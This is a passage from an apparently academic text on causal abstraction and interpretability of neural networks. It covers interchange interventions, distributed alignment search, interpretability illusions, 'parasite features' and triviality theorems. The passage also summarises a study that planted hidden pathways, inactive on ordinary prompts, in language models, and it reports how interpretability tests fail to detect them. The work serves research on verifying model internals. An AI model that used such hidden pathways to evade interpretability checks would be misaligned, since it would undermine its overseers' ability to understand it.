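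High accuracy does not guarantee low divergence. Grant and colleagues compared two ways of training an alignment on a small network that sorts artificial data into ten classes. Training it to produce the right outputs gave an accuracy of 0.997 and a distance of 0.032, while training it to keep swapped states close to natural states with the intended values gave 0.9988 and 0.007. When they applied alignments to classes left out of training, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. They caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it, and that they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

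Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed silent on every ordinary test prompt, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 when the models had to choose between "he" and "she". Successes that used the wrong mechanism therefore tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones.

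A test further along in the network worked better. Liu and Chen restricted later units to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

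In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. About 30% did in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real information. Such hidden pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but the low figures don't include pathways that work through unusual combinations of normal values.

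## Where interchange tests cannot separate cause from constituent

In the hand-built network, the alignment map specifies which activations make up P. For a trained network, researchers have to propose a map and test it by swapping the activations it picks out and counting how often the output agrees with the high-level model. This count is the usual evidence that a concept inside a network caused an output, but several accounts of what the swapped activations are can fit the same count. Better-chosen swaps can settle most of these disputes, but not whether P causes the answer or only accompanies the activations that do.

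### Learning where to swap

**Interchange-intervention accuracy** is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts:

accuracy = (swaps after which the two answers agree) / (swaps tested)

With N inputs and one high-level variable, there are N² possible swaps, because any input can be the base and any can be the source. Researchers usually test a sample of them.

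Every swap needs a location, and trained networks seldom reserve particular units for a variable. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed **distributed alignment search** (DAS), which learns the location:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, d, for the variable.
2. The network processes the base and the source. DAS multiplies each hidden state by a rotation matrix, which describes the same state with new axes.
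3. DAS replaces d of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's and keeps the others.
4. It rotates the result back, and the network finishes the run.
5. It compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The rotation matters because a variable can be spread over several units, as x₁ was in the two-unit example. In a network trained on the paired-relations task, with 16 units per layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 for P and Q together in the first layer, while a search over groups of units reached at most 0.60. The DAS accuracy was measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, so it does not show how well the rotation works on new swaps.

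### What a perfect score establishes

A perfect score rules out the mistake Millière and Buckner describe, of finding information the network does not use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example with a network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and another holds the total. Only the unit with the total is connected to the output. A **probe**, a model trained to read information from activations, would read the partial sum perfectly. But if the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's leaves the output at 6, while the high-level model predicts 12.

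If the swaps succeed for every base and source, every change to the partial sum in the high-level model has an equivalent change at the location under test. Geiger and colleagues conclude that if the same holds for the other intermediate variable, the procedure is a constructive abstraction of the network. Lorenz and Tull, however, prove that success on interchange interventions amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to certain input states, so it does not cover activations that no input produces.

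Most experiments establish less than this, because they test only some of the swaps. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) says that high accuracy supports the match on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. Sampling error is part of the reason. By the standard binomial calculation, a perfect record on 1,000 random swaps gives 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at least about 99.6%. The choice of swaps matters too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. Swapping each high-level variable with probability 0.1 is a milder test than doing so with probability 0.5, so the two scores support different claims.

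As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, the score also ignores the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph, and uses only its output after an intervention. Two high-level models that predict the same outputs for the tested swaps therefore get the same score, however different they are inside. A perfect score can even come from a rotation that combines an unused direction with one that is normally inactive.

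### Failures behind an average

A score below 100% shows how many swaps failed but not which inputs they failed on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a pattern by treating two inputs as interchangeable if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are interchangeable, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

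In one experiment, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. The experiment tested the hypothesis that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to retrieve the answer. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were interchangeable. The hypothesis held when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, and failed for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features picked out a set of new inputs on which 98% of swaps succeeded.

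In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested a site in Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3% of swaps on new inputs succeeded, but about 98% succeeded when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Success within a group is evidence for a variable only if the variable changes within that group, and here the language does not. When both cities are English-speaking, the right answer is "English" before and after the swap, so a site with no effect would also pass.

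Unsuitable test inputs can also hide a failure completely. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, audited 50 small image networks. Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink, and a digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit selects one of the other two, the left if it is small and the right if it is large, and the network has to report whether the selected digit is large. Each digit has its own encoder, which ends in a single on-off unit, and in most of the networks the answer depends only on these three units. In the intended high-level model, each unit records whether its digit is large.

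Five of the networks had trained only on images in which every large digit was red and every small one was green. They answered correctly on 100% of new images of this kind. When Khanzadeh and colleagues replaced or recoloured digits, making up to two changes at a time, the intended model mispredicted these networks' answers 52% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour. For ten networks trained on images in which colour and size were less closely linked, the model mispredicted 1% of answers.

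An interchange test confined to the new images in this audit would have missed the error, as measuring accuracy on them did. In every source image with a large first digit, that digit is also red, so "large" and "red" predict the same answer for every swap. Determining which one the unit records requires an image where the two differ, such as one with a small red first digit.

### The same variable at two successive layers

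Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differed in a single word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The high-level model has a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". DAS found this variable with an accuracy of 1.00 at both layer 9 and layer 11. The state at the layer-9 site might cause the state at the layer-11 site, or the two might together realise the variable.

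We can reproduce the problem by adding a layer to the hand-built network that copies the first:

k₁ = max(0, h₁)

k₂ = max(0, h₂)

and similarly for h₃ and h₄. Activations are never negative here, so the copies are exact. We can now align P with h₁ and h₂, with k₁ and k₂, or with all four, and every swap succeeds under each alignment. The accuracy score gives no reason to prefer one.

The researcher can learn more from a blocking experiment, which swaps the earlier site while holding the later site at its base value. In the copying network, the answer stays the same, because h₁ and h₂ affect it only through k₁ and k₂. If the answer in BERT followed the source instead, layer 9 would have another route to the output. The researcher can also check whether swapping layer 9 alone changes the layer-11 site to its source value. Together, these results would show whether the earlier activations cause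 the later ones and whether they must do so to affect the answer.

They would not show which alignment is right. If P is a state of k₁ and k₂, then h₁ and h₂ are causes of P. If P is a process that lasts for both layers, h₁ and h₂ are constituents of P and also causes of its later constituents. Likewise, in the mimosa, the release of potassium is part of the leaf movement and causes the later collapse of the tissue. Blocking can reveal the causal order, which the single-site swap is too weak to do. Researchers must still decide how long the variable lasts, and this need not be settled by experiment.

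The earlier site may also hold only the values from which the variable is computed. Even the items in the paired-relations task pass the swap test. Copying w and x from the source into the base changes the answer exactly as P predicts, although the network has not yet compared anything. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by training a second rotation inside the first to see whether part of the site held the identity of a single word or item. In BERT it did, with an accuracy of up to 0.98 at layer 9. They concluded that the site was a "data structure" of two word identities and did not encode the entailment relation. In the paired-relations network, the same check gave chance accuracy, about 0.5, so the site for P seems to hold the relation itself.

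The word identities determine whether one word entails the other, so an alignment map can still count them as realisers of entailment. But if a later layer compares the words, their identities also cause the result of that comparison. Geiger and colleagues report this check only for layer 9, so their results don't show whether BERT has made the comparison by layer 11.

Li and colleagues found a clearer case in GPT-2 small, which they trained to evaluate "(c₁ and c₂) or c₃", where each c compares two symbols in the prompt. A site in layer 7 held "c₁ and c₂" almost perfectly, and an earlier site in layer 5 scored above chance for the same variable. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, c₁ was false throughout one of the groups. They concluded that the layer-5 site held c₁, an input to the conjunction.

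### A site close to the output

A swap near the end of a network may change the answer because the site holds P, a variable that affects the answer, or because it already holds the answer. These explanations predict different results when the source input has the same answer as the base input but a different value of P, or the same value of P but a different answer.

For the base input (1, 0, 1, 1), P is "different", Q is "same" and the answer is "no". The table gives the predicted answer after a swap from each of four sources.

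| Source | P in the source | Answer to the source | If the site holds P | If it holds the answer | If it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | same | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | same | no | yes | no | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | different | yes | no | yes | no |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | different | no | no | no | no |

A researcher who used only sources with a matching second pair, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), could not tell P from the answer. With all four sources, the results match the predictions for P half the time, whether the site holds the answer or has no effect. An accuracy of 0.50 therefore doesn't distinguish these two cases, but the individual results do.

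This affects how we read the scores for the trained paired-relations network. With 32 units per layer, the best accuracy for a model that contains only P was 0.99 in the first layer, 0.65 in the second and 0.50 in the third. The decline suggests that P could no longer be manipulated separately by the third layer. We would expect this if that layer held only the answer, but the average does not confirm that it did.

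Li and colleagues' GPT-2 model shows the opposite mistake, in which a site that holds one cause of the answer is taken to hold the answer itself. DAS found a site in layer 7 with an accuracy of about 0.78 for the final answer. Grouping the inputs showed that the swaps worked mainly when "c₁ and c₂" was false. The answer on those inputs is c₃, and a separate search confirmed that the site held c₃.

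The score of 0.78 is close to what we should expect from a site that holds only c₃. A swap at that site fails when c₃ is false in the source and "c₁ and c₂" differs between the base and the source. Each comparison is true half the time, so "c₁ and c₂" is true a quarter of the time, and the probability of failure on randomly chosen pairs is ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about 19%. A perfect site for c₃ would therefore score about 0.81 as a site for the answer.

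An interchange test can show whether a site holds the variable or the answer only if it uses input pairs that separate the two. No such pairs exist if the variable and the answer have the same value on every input, as they would in a task with only one comparison. Even when the pairs show that a site holds the answer, the site may be either a cause or a constituent of the answer, depending on whether "the answer" means the last unit's activation or an earlier state.

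### Two descriptions of one circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard use M for the three-comparison procedure, with B₁ and B₂ in place of P and Q. They use M\* for the circuit in which D₁ is idle and the output copies D₂.

Here 1 stands for "same" or "yes" and 0 for "different" or "no". The translation sets B₁ equal to D₁ and sets B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree. Yet B₁ is a cause of the answer in M, while D₁ has no effect in M\*.

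To reproduce an intervention on B₁, a researcher has to replace the functions for both D₁ and D₂. The new functions must give B₁ its new value, preserve B₂'s value as the record of whether y and z match, and produce the answer M would give.

| Intervention in M | New value of D₁ | New function for D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set B₁ to 1 | 1 | 1 if y and z match, 0 if they differ |
| Set B₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 if y and z differ, 0 if they match |

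Geiger and colleagues describe their example as setting B₁ to 0, but the replacement they print, which fixes D₁ at 1 and makes D₂ check whether y and z match, is the one for setting B₁ to 1. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), where the second pair matches, M answers "no" when B₁ is set to 0. The printed replacement gives D₂ the value 1, so M\* would answer "yes", whereas the corrected replacement gives D₂ the value 0, so M\* answers "no". The slip doesn't affect their argument, because a correct replacement exists for both values of B₁.

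An ordinary swap easily distinguishes the circuits. Swapping B₁ in M changes the answer whenever the source has a different value, whereas swapping D₁ in M\* never does. If matching and differing pairs are equally common, D₁ would score 50% as a site for P. The circuits become hard to distinguish only if the researcher may translate M\* into M before swapping, because every swap then succeeds and the score is 100%. One can conclude either that M\* implements M, or that M\* computes the answer in one step and the translation supplies the rest of M's structure.

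Limiting the test to rotations, as DAS usually does, separates the two circuits again. Suppose that a layer contains only D₁ and D₂, and consider two swaps:

- The base has (D₁, D₂) = (1, 1) and the source has (0, 1). M predicts that the answer changes from "yes" to "no".
- The base has (1, 0) and the source has (0, 0). M predicts that the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

The difference between source and base is the same in both cases, so the swap moves D₂ by the same amount whatever the rotation. The same shift can't take D₂ from "yes" to "no" in one case and from "no" to "yes" in the other, so DAS can't reach 100% on this layer.

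The limit in this case comes from the translations the test permits and has little to do with the nature of constitution. But we can't tell from the score which translations to permit, and Geiger and colleagues' minimal sense of implementation allows the one used here.

Ten of the networks in Khanzadeh and colleagues' audit have a unit much like D₁. The researchers trained the unit for the first digit to indicate the digit's size, but built each network so that its output depended on a second encoder instead. The unit was right 99% of the time even when ink and size disagreed, so it would have passed a probing test, but flipping it did not change the output.

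Their automated audit nevertheless missed the problem. It started with 64 high-level models and tested only interventions on which the remaining models disagreed. In all 64, the output depended on the unit, so this selection rule gave no reason to flip it. When the audit could intervene on internal units and make up to two changes at a time, all of its guarantees for these networks were wrong. Twenty random interventions afterwards exposed 93% of these wrong guarantees. Testing only where candidate models disagree saves effort, but it can't detect an error that all the candidates share.

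### Causing the answer or only tracking what causes it

The remaining dispute is Baumgartner's question of whether P causes the answer in the original hand-built network or is an epiphenomenon that only tracks h₁ and h₂.

The unused unit in the image networks tracks the size of the digit, but it is separate from the encoder that the output depends on. A researcher can swap either one without changing the other and see which affects the output. P, however, is a function of h₁ and h₂, so every swap that changes P does so by changing at least one of them.

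Both views therefore predict the same answer for every base and every source, so they have the same interchange-intervention accuracy. Unlike M and M\*, they also require the same operations on the network, so restricting the permitted rotations would not distinguish them. For a similar reason, experiments cannot distinguish constitution from the rival common-cause explanation.

In *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation* (2018), Baumgartner extends the objection to all empirical evidence for irreducible mental causes. Ideal experiments can conclusively identify causal structures that involve no such supervenience, but here researchers have to choose between the models on metaphysical or pragmatic grounds.

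Woodward's check on whether different realisers have the same effect can still show that P is a bad summary, but if P passes, the result is consistent with both views. This limit arises because P supervenes on its activations, so it would remain even with perfect instruments, unlimited data and swaps between every pair of inputs. The dispute disappears only if P, like total cholesterol, is nothing more than its components.

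## Alignments that join unrelated directions

In the hand-built network, swapping h₁ and h₂ changes the answer because later units use them to compare the pairs. But a swap can produce the predicted change even when the network never uses the supposed variable. This requires one direction in the hidden state that separates the inputs, another that steers the output, and a learned alignment map that links the two.

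### A two-coordinate example

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, and it has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. We can reduce their example to a hidden state with two coordinates, a and b:

- a is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and later layers ignore it.
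- b decides the verb. The model writes "are" if b is positive and "is" if b is negative.

In "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", the subject is singular, so b is −0.5 and the model continues with "is".

Suppose a researcher proposes that gender determines the verb, with "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones. This is false, because the model writes "is" for both. But distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction along which to swap, could learn the direction halfway between the a and b axes. A swap along this direction replaces the base's value of a + b with the source's and leaves the base's value of a − b unchanged.

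| Base | Source | State before | State after | Verb after | Researcher's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | feminine | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | are | are |
| feminine | masculine | (1, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | is | is |
| masculine | masculine | (−1, −0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | is | is |
| feminine | feminine | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | is | are |

In the first row, the model writes "are" although it would write "is" after either sentence on its own. The swap in the last row fails because replacing a state with an identical one changes nothing. A researcher who tested only swaps between genders would report 100% accuracy.

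The effect disappears if the researcher replaces both coordinates. The masculine base then has the state (1, −0.5), as if its subject were feminine, and the model still writes "is". The diagonal swap changes the verb only because it turns a difference in *a* into a difference in *b*, which the network never does.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this mechanism under stricter conditions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called the result an interpretability illusion. Their first direction is causally disconnected, so no value along it affects the output. Their second is dormant, which means ordinary inputs hardly differ along it, although an unusual value would change the output. In the example, a is disconnected and b is dormant.

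"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" illustrates the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. When the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the base's third unit with the source's gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Replacing only the component along the diagonal of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), which also produces an output of 5. Yet the first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0 in ordinary runs.

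Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then stops at "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. Earlier researchers had found that certain attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, but had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. (An MLP is a sub-network that adds its output to the residual stream, the running hidden state that later layers take as input.) DAS nevertheless found a direction in this MLP that seemed to encode the repeated name's position.

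The table compares it with a direction that DAS found in the residual stream. Each figure is the percentage by which a swap reduced the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the log-odds favour the wrong name.

| What the swap replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
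| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that can't affect the output by itself is removed, and replacing all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. An MLP has many directions that its output weights ignore. In this one, the weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so they ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which contain nothing learned about names, they could still find a direction that had an effect, and the effect was even stronger.

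They considered another explanation, that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the name's position and normally cancel out, and that a swap along one would stop them from cancelling. They thought this unlikely because they expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP between two communicating components.

### Whether using ignored directions is a fault

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful representation can extend into directions that later weights map to zero, because the variation that earlier layers produce need not line up with the directions that later layers use.

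Wu and colleagues use the third unit of the copying network as their example, which both sides accept as carrying x. Part of this unit's direction has no effect on the output, since a fall in the second unit can offset a rise in the third. Removing that part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, they calculate that a swap along this remaining direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. The faithful direction would then be an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' check.

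The 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, brings the output back to 5. The same holds for the suspect diagonal, so both directions pass the check in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between them artificial here, because describing the hidden layer with rotated axes gives the diagonal the role of the third unit. They argue that a comparable rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

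Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiments. The MLP swap changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and it may not work for other facts.

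Geiger, whose group developed DAS, also co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. In it, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that a swap can "fabricate" a variable, and that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. This left it unclear whether a fabricated variable could score highly on new inputs.

### Three assumptions and a theorem

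Sutter and colleagues report such cases, which they call parasite features. A parasite feature combines two causally independent directions:

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs that have some feature from those that lack it.
- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when the hidden state moves far enough along it.

The discriminative direction may carry information that the model uses for other tasks. The steering direction may also vary in ordinary runs, so a swap can produce a state that the model reaches on other inputs. This makes parasite features harder to detect than most divergent representations (states that no input produces).

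To see when such a link is possible, we can write a swap along one learned coordinate as

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction the map reads from and w is the direction it writes to. For a rotation, r and w are the same. If the discriminative and steering directions are at right angles, and inputs differ only along the first, a rotation can turn at most half of that difference into movement along the second. An invertible linear map can read from one direction and write to another, as long as r · w is 1, and it can amplify the movement as much as it needs to.

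Theorem 1 concerns these linear maps. It makes three assumptions:

1. A steering direction exists. Beyond one threshold along it, the network gives the output that the algorithm gives when the feature is present. Beyond the opposite threshold, it gives the output for when the feature is absent.
2. A discriminative direction exists. Inputs with the feature lie above a positive threshold along it, and inputs without it lie below the corresponding negative one.
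3. The classes are compact enough, and far enough apart, for one amplification to work for every pair. It has to carry a state past the steering threshold when base and source differ in the feature, and must not do so when they agree.

Suppose the two directions are at right angles. Inputs with the feature lie between 1.1 and 1.3 on the discriminative direction, inputs without it lie between −1.3 and −1.1, and the threshold is 1. On the steering direction, all inputs lie within 0.5 of zero and the thresholds are 3 and −3.

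The amplification must be more than (0.5 + 3)/(2 × 1), or 1.75, so that every swap between classes crosses the threshold of 3, and less than (3 − 0.5)/0.2, or 12.5, so that no swap within a class does. With an amplification of 2, a swap from a source at (1.2, 0) into a base at (−1.2, 0) gives (1.2, 4.8), which is past the threshold, while a swap within a class moves the state by at most 0.4 along the steering direction. A rotation that mixed the two directions equally would move the same base to only 1.2 along the steering direction, which is short of the threshold.

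The theorem concludes that the algorithm is then an abstraction of the network under some invertible linear map. The proof needs two assumptions that the theorem does not state, and it works once they are added. The first is that the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, which is necessary because swapping an input with itself changes nothing under any invertible map. The second is that a state that stays between the steering thresholds keeps its ordinary answer. The definition of a steering direction doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only states beyond the thresholds.

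A second theorem shows that rotations can also find parasite features, but under stricter conditions. Because a rotation can't amplify, the discriminative threshold has to exceed the steering threshold plus the largest ordinary value on the steering direction. In the numerical example, it would have to rise from 1 to more than 3.5. Variation within each class must also be small along both directions. The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which sends states past the wrong threshold. Adding the two directions fixes the proof.

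### Gender and verb number in pythia-1b

Sutter and colleagues first tried to make a language model behave as though a subject's gender controlled the number of its verb. They trained alignment maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. They compared plain rotations with a slightly richer map, which rotates the hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. The swap replaces the first of these two coordinates.

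In pythia-1b, which handles both gender and number agreement well, plain rotations had some effect on the verb but didn't align the two features consistently. The richer map had a strong effect across layers. In layer 11 of Qwen2-1.5b, it raised the log-odds of the intended verb form by 2.83, compared with 1.51 for a rotation, which means it multiplied the odds by about 17 rather than 4.5. In GPT2-medium, however, rotations did about as well as the richer map. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether those rotations found parasite features.

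The task doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 1, because pythia-1b normally gives singular verbs to feminine singular subjects. As in the last row of the two-coordinate example, swapping one feminine subject for another cannot be expected to produce "are", the plural verb that the proposed algorithm would require. Sutter and colleagues instead trained swaps within a gender to leave the odds unchanged. The experiment shows that a swap can make gender control the verb, but not that the full algorithm is an abstraction of the model.

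### Carrying the one in Llama3.1-8b

The second task concerns a variable that a researcher might seriously propose, the carry in two-digit addition. A model could record whether the ones digits sum to more than nine and, if so, add one to the tens digit. With 27 + 64 as the base, there is a carry and the answer is 91. The sum 18 + 11 has no carry, so swapping its carry variable into the base should change the answer to 81.

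Llama3.1-8b gets over 99% of these sums right. Rotations couldn't align it with the carry variable, but the richer map could. Sutter and colleagues then trained the map to make the same carry information change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. It succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps for every amount. No sensible procedure for addition adds 3 to the answer whenever the ones digits carry, so the map's success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable at this site.

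This result doesn't prove that the carry feature is a parasite, though. Even if the model used the discriminative direction to carry the one, a flexible map could link that direction to a change of three.

They got a similar result with template sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". With the map, they could use the subject's topic, food or entertainment, to control the sentiment Llama reported, although only the adjectives should affect it. On new sentences, swaps between topics made the target label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

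### The evidence that the directions are unrelated

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter and colleagues only partly define this term. They give two conditions they believe are generally sufficient. One is that the directions concern conceptually distinct and causally unrelated features of the training data. The other is that they do not interact in the model's computation, so that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary along the steering direction.

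Gender and verb number plausibly meet the first condition, since English verbs don't agree with their subjects in gender. The carry and the tens digit don't, because the tens digit depends on the carry in any correct addition. The case against the carry feature therefore rests on the second condition.

Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to points throughout the plane formed by the map's two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In both parasitic tasks, one diagonal separated the two classes of prompts and the other separated the two kinds of output. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, the prompts lay inside the output regions that matched their class, so a single direction could separate both the classes and the outputs.

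They treat the right angle between the diagonals as the sign of a parasite, but the positions of the prompts are better evidence. The learned map can stretch the plane, so a right angle there may not be a right angle in the hidden state. In the parasitic tasks, both classes lay in a region where the output did not change, so moving a prompt to where the other class lies did not change its answer. Moving a prompt this way is the same check as replacing both a and b in the two-coordinate example.

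Removing the plane from Llama's hidden state altogether lowered addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead gave an accuracy of 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13, over ten trials. The model evidently doesn't need the plane for most sums, but the drop is more than twice the reported variation between random planes, so the plane may still contribute slightly.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components can compensate for one that a researcher removes, so a plane that normally carries the one could seem dispensable. Holding later components at their ordinary values during the removal would help to expose such compensation. The same removal test isn't available for gender and verb number, because there is no correct performance to lose. The results also don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in Llama, perhaps in a form that linear maps can't find.

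### Cause, constituent or means of control

In the two-coordinate example, gender is not a cause of the verb, because a does not affect b in an ordinary run. The quantity that the swap sets, a + b, is a better candidate, because some intervention on it changes the verb, which is roughly what Woodward's revised definition of a cause requires. But it fails his later test, that different realisers of a value should have the same effect. The ordinary feminine state (1, −0.5) and the swapped state (0, 0.5) both have an a + b of 0.5, but the verb is "is" in the first and "are" in the second.

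The coordinates a and b constitute a + b, since they fix its value, but this doesn't make a + b a constituent of the process that chooses the verb. Craver and colleagues hold that a constituent lies causally between input and output, and here changing the subject's gender has no effect on the verb.

A parasite is harder to exclude on these grounds when the network already solves the task. In the numerical example for Theorem 1, suppose that the network computes the feature correctly by another route. Setting the learned coordinate to "present" or "absent" still changes the answer as predicted, and the coordinate is 1.2 both after the swap and in ordinary runs with the feature. The parasite would therefore pass all four of Craver and colleagues' matched experiments. An experimenter would notice the problem only by also checking the steering direction, where the swapped state is at 4.8 and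 ordinary states are within 0.5 of zero.

Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. This is reasonable for the steering direction, since moving Llama's hidden state along it changes the answer. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the direction's link to the carry, because the swap supplies that link. An engineer could use the steering direction to raise or lower Llama's answers without knowing whether the ones digits carry. But the direction would help to explain why Llama answered 91 only if the hidden state's ordinary value along it for that sum affected the answer.

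## When too many algorithms fit the same network

A linear map can join two directions that a network keeps separate, and an unrestricted map can do far more. Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

### Rocks, walls and programs

On the simplest account, an object runs a program if we can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this makes running a program trivial. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds, while a rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second. If we let A mean "the first or third of these states" and B mean "the second or fourth", the rock has run the program. The same method works for a wall or anything else that keeps changing.

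David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a pairing of this kind describes only what the rock happened to do. A program also determines what would have happened from other states, and its states have parts that affect one another. He therefore required the object to divide into parts whose causal relations match the program's rules.

Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. The alignment map assigns variables to separate parts of a network, and the consistency equation compares the effects of interventions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that these conditions don't prevent triviality if the map can be any invertible function. Geiger and colleagues call this a stronger triviality argument than earlier ones because it holds even when the causal structure must match.

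### The any-algorithm theorem

According to the theorem, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Each layer is injective, so it never turns two different states into the same state. The network therefore keeps all the information in its input.
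3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that produces it without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right causal order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

"Every algorithm" means every one that gives the right answers and fits into the network. The relation between algorithm and network is abstraction-under-translation with all translations allowed, and it covers only interchange interventions.

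The proof works like a lookup table. We number all the hidden states that ordinary runs produce at some layer. The map then redescribes each state so that every coordinate contains the state's number, which means any single coordinate identifies the whole state. To find the value of P, we look up the input that produced the state and run the algorithm on it.

Now suppose we swap P's coordinate from a run on input 7 into a run on input 3. P's coordinate now contains a 7 and the others contain a 3. No input produces this combination, so we can have the map translate it back into any unused hidden state. We choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give for input 3 with P's value from input 7. Such a state is always available, because uncountably many hidden states produce each answer, while the table has only countably many entries.

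The construction doesn't depend on how the network computes its answers. It also passes Woodward's test that different realisers of a value should have the same effect, since the table gives the algorithm's answer for each. It presumably fails his vaguer coherence requirement, because the realisers of a value have nothing in common except their place in the table.

The hand-built network for the paired-relations task fails the second condition. Its first layer has the state (0, 0, 0, 0) for both the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), so it no longer distinguishes w = 0 from w = 1. If we set w to 1 in the algorithm that stores w and leaves the comparisons to the end, it should answer "no" for the first input, where x is 0, and "yes" for the second, where x is 1. The network has the same hidden state in both cases, so no map can produce both answers. Even an unrestricted test can therefore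 rule out an algorithm that needs information the network has discarded.

Real networks seem to discard less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights are almost certain to be injective. In a small network trained on the paired-relations task, they compared the hidden states for 1,280,000 inputs and found no two the same.

### Learning such maps

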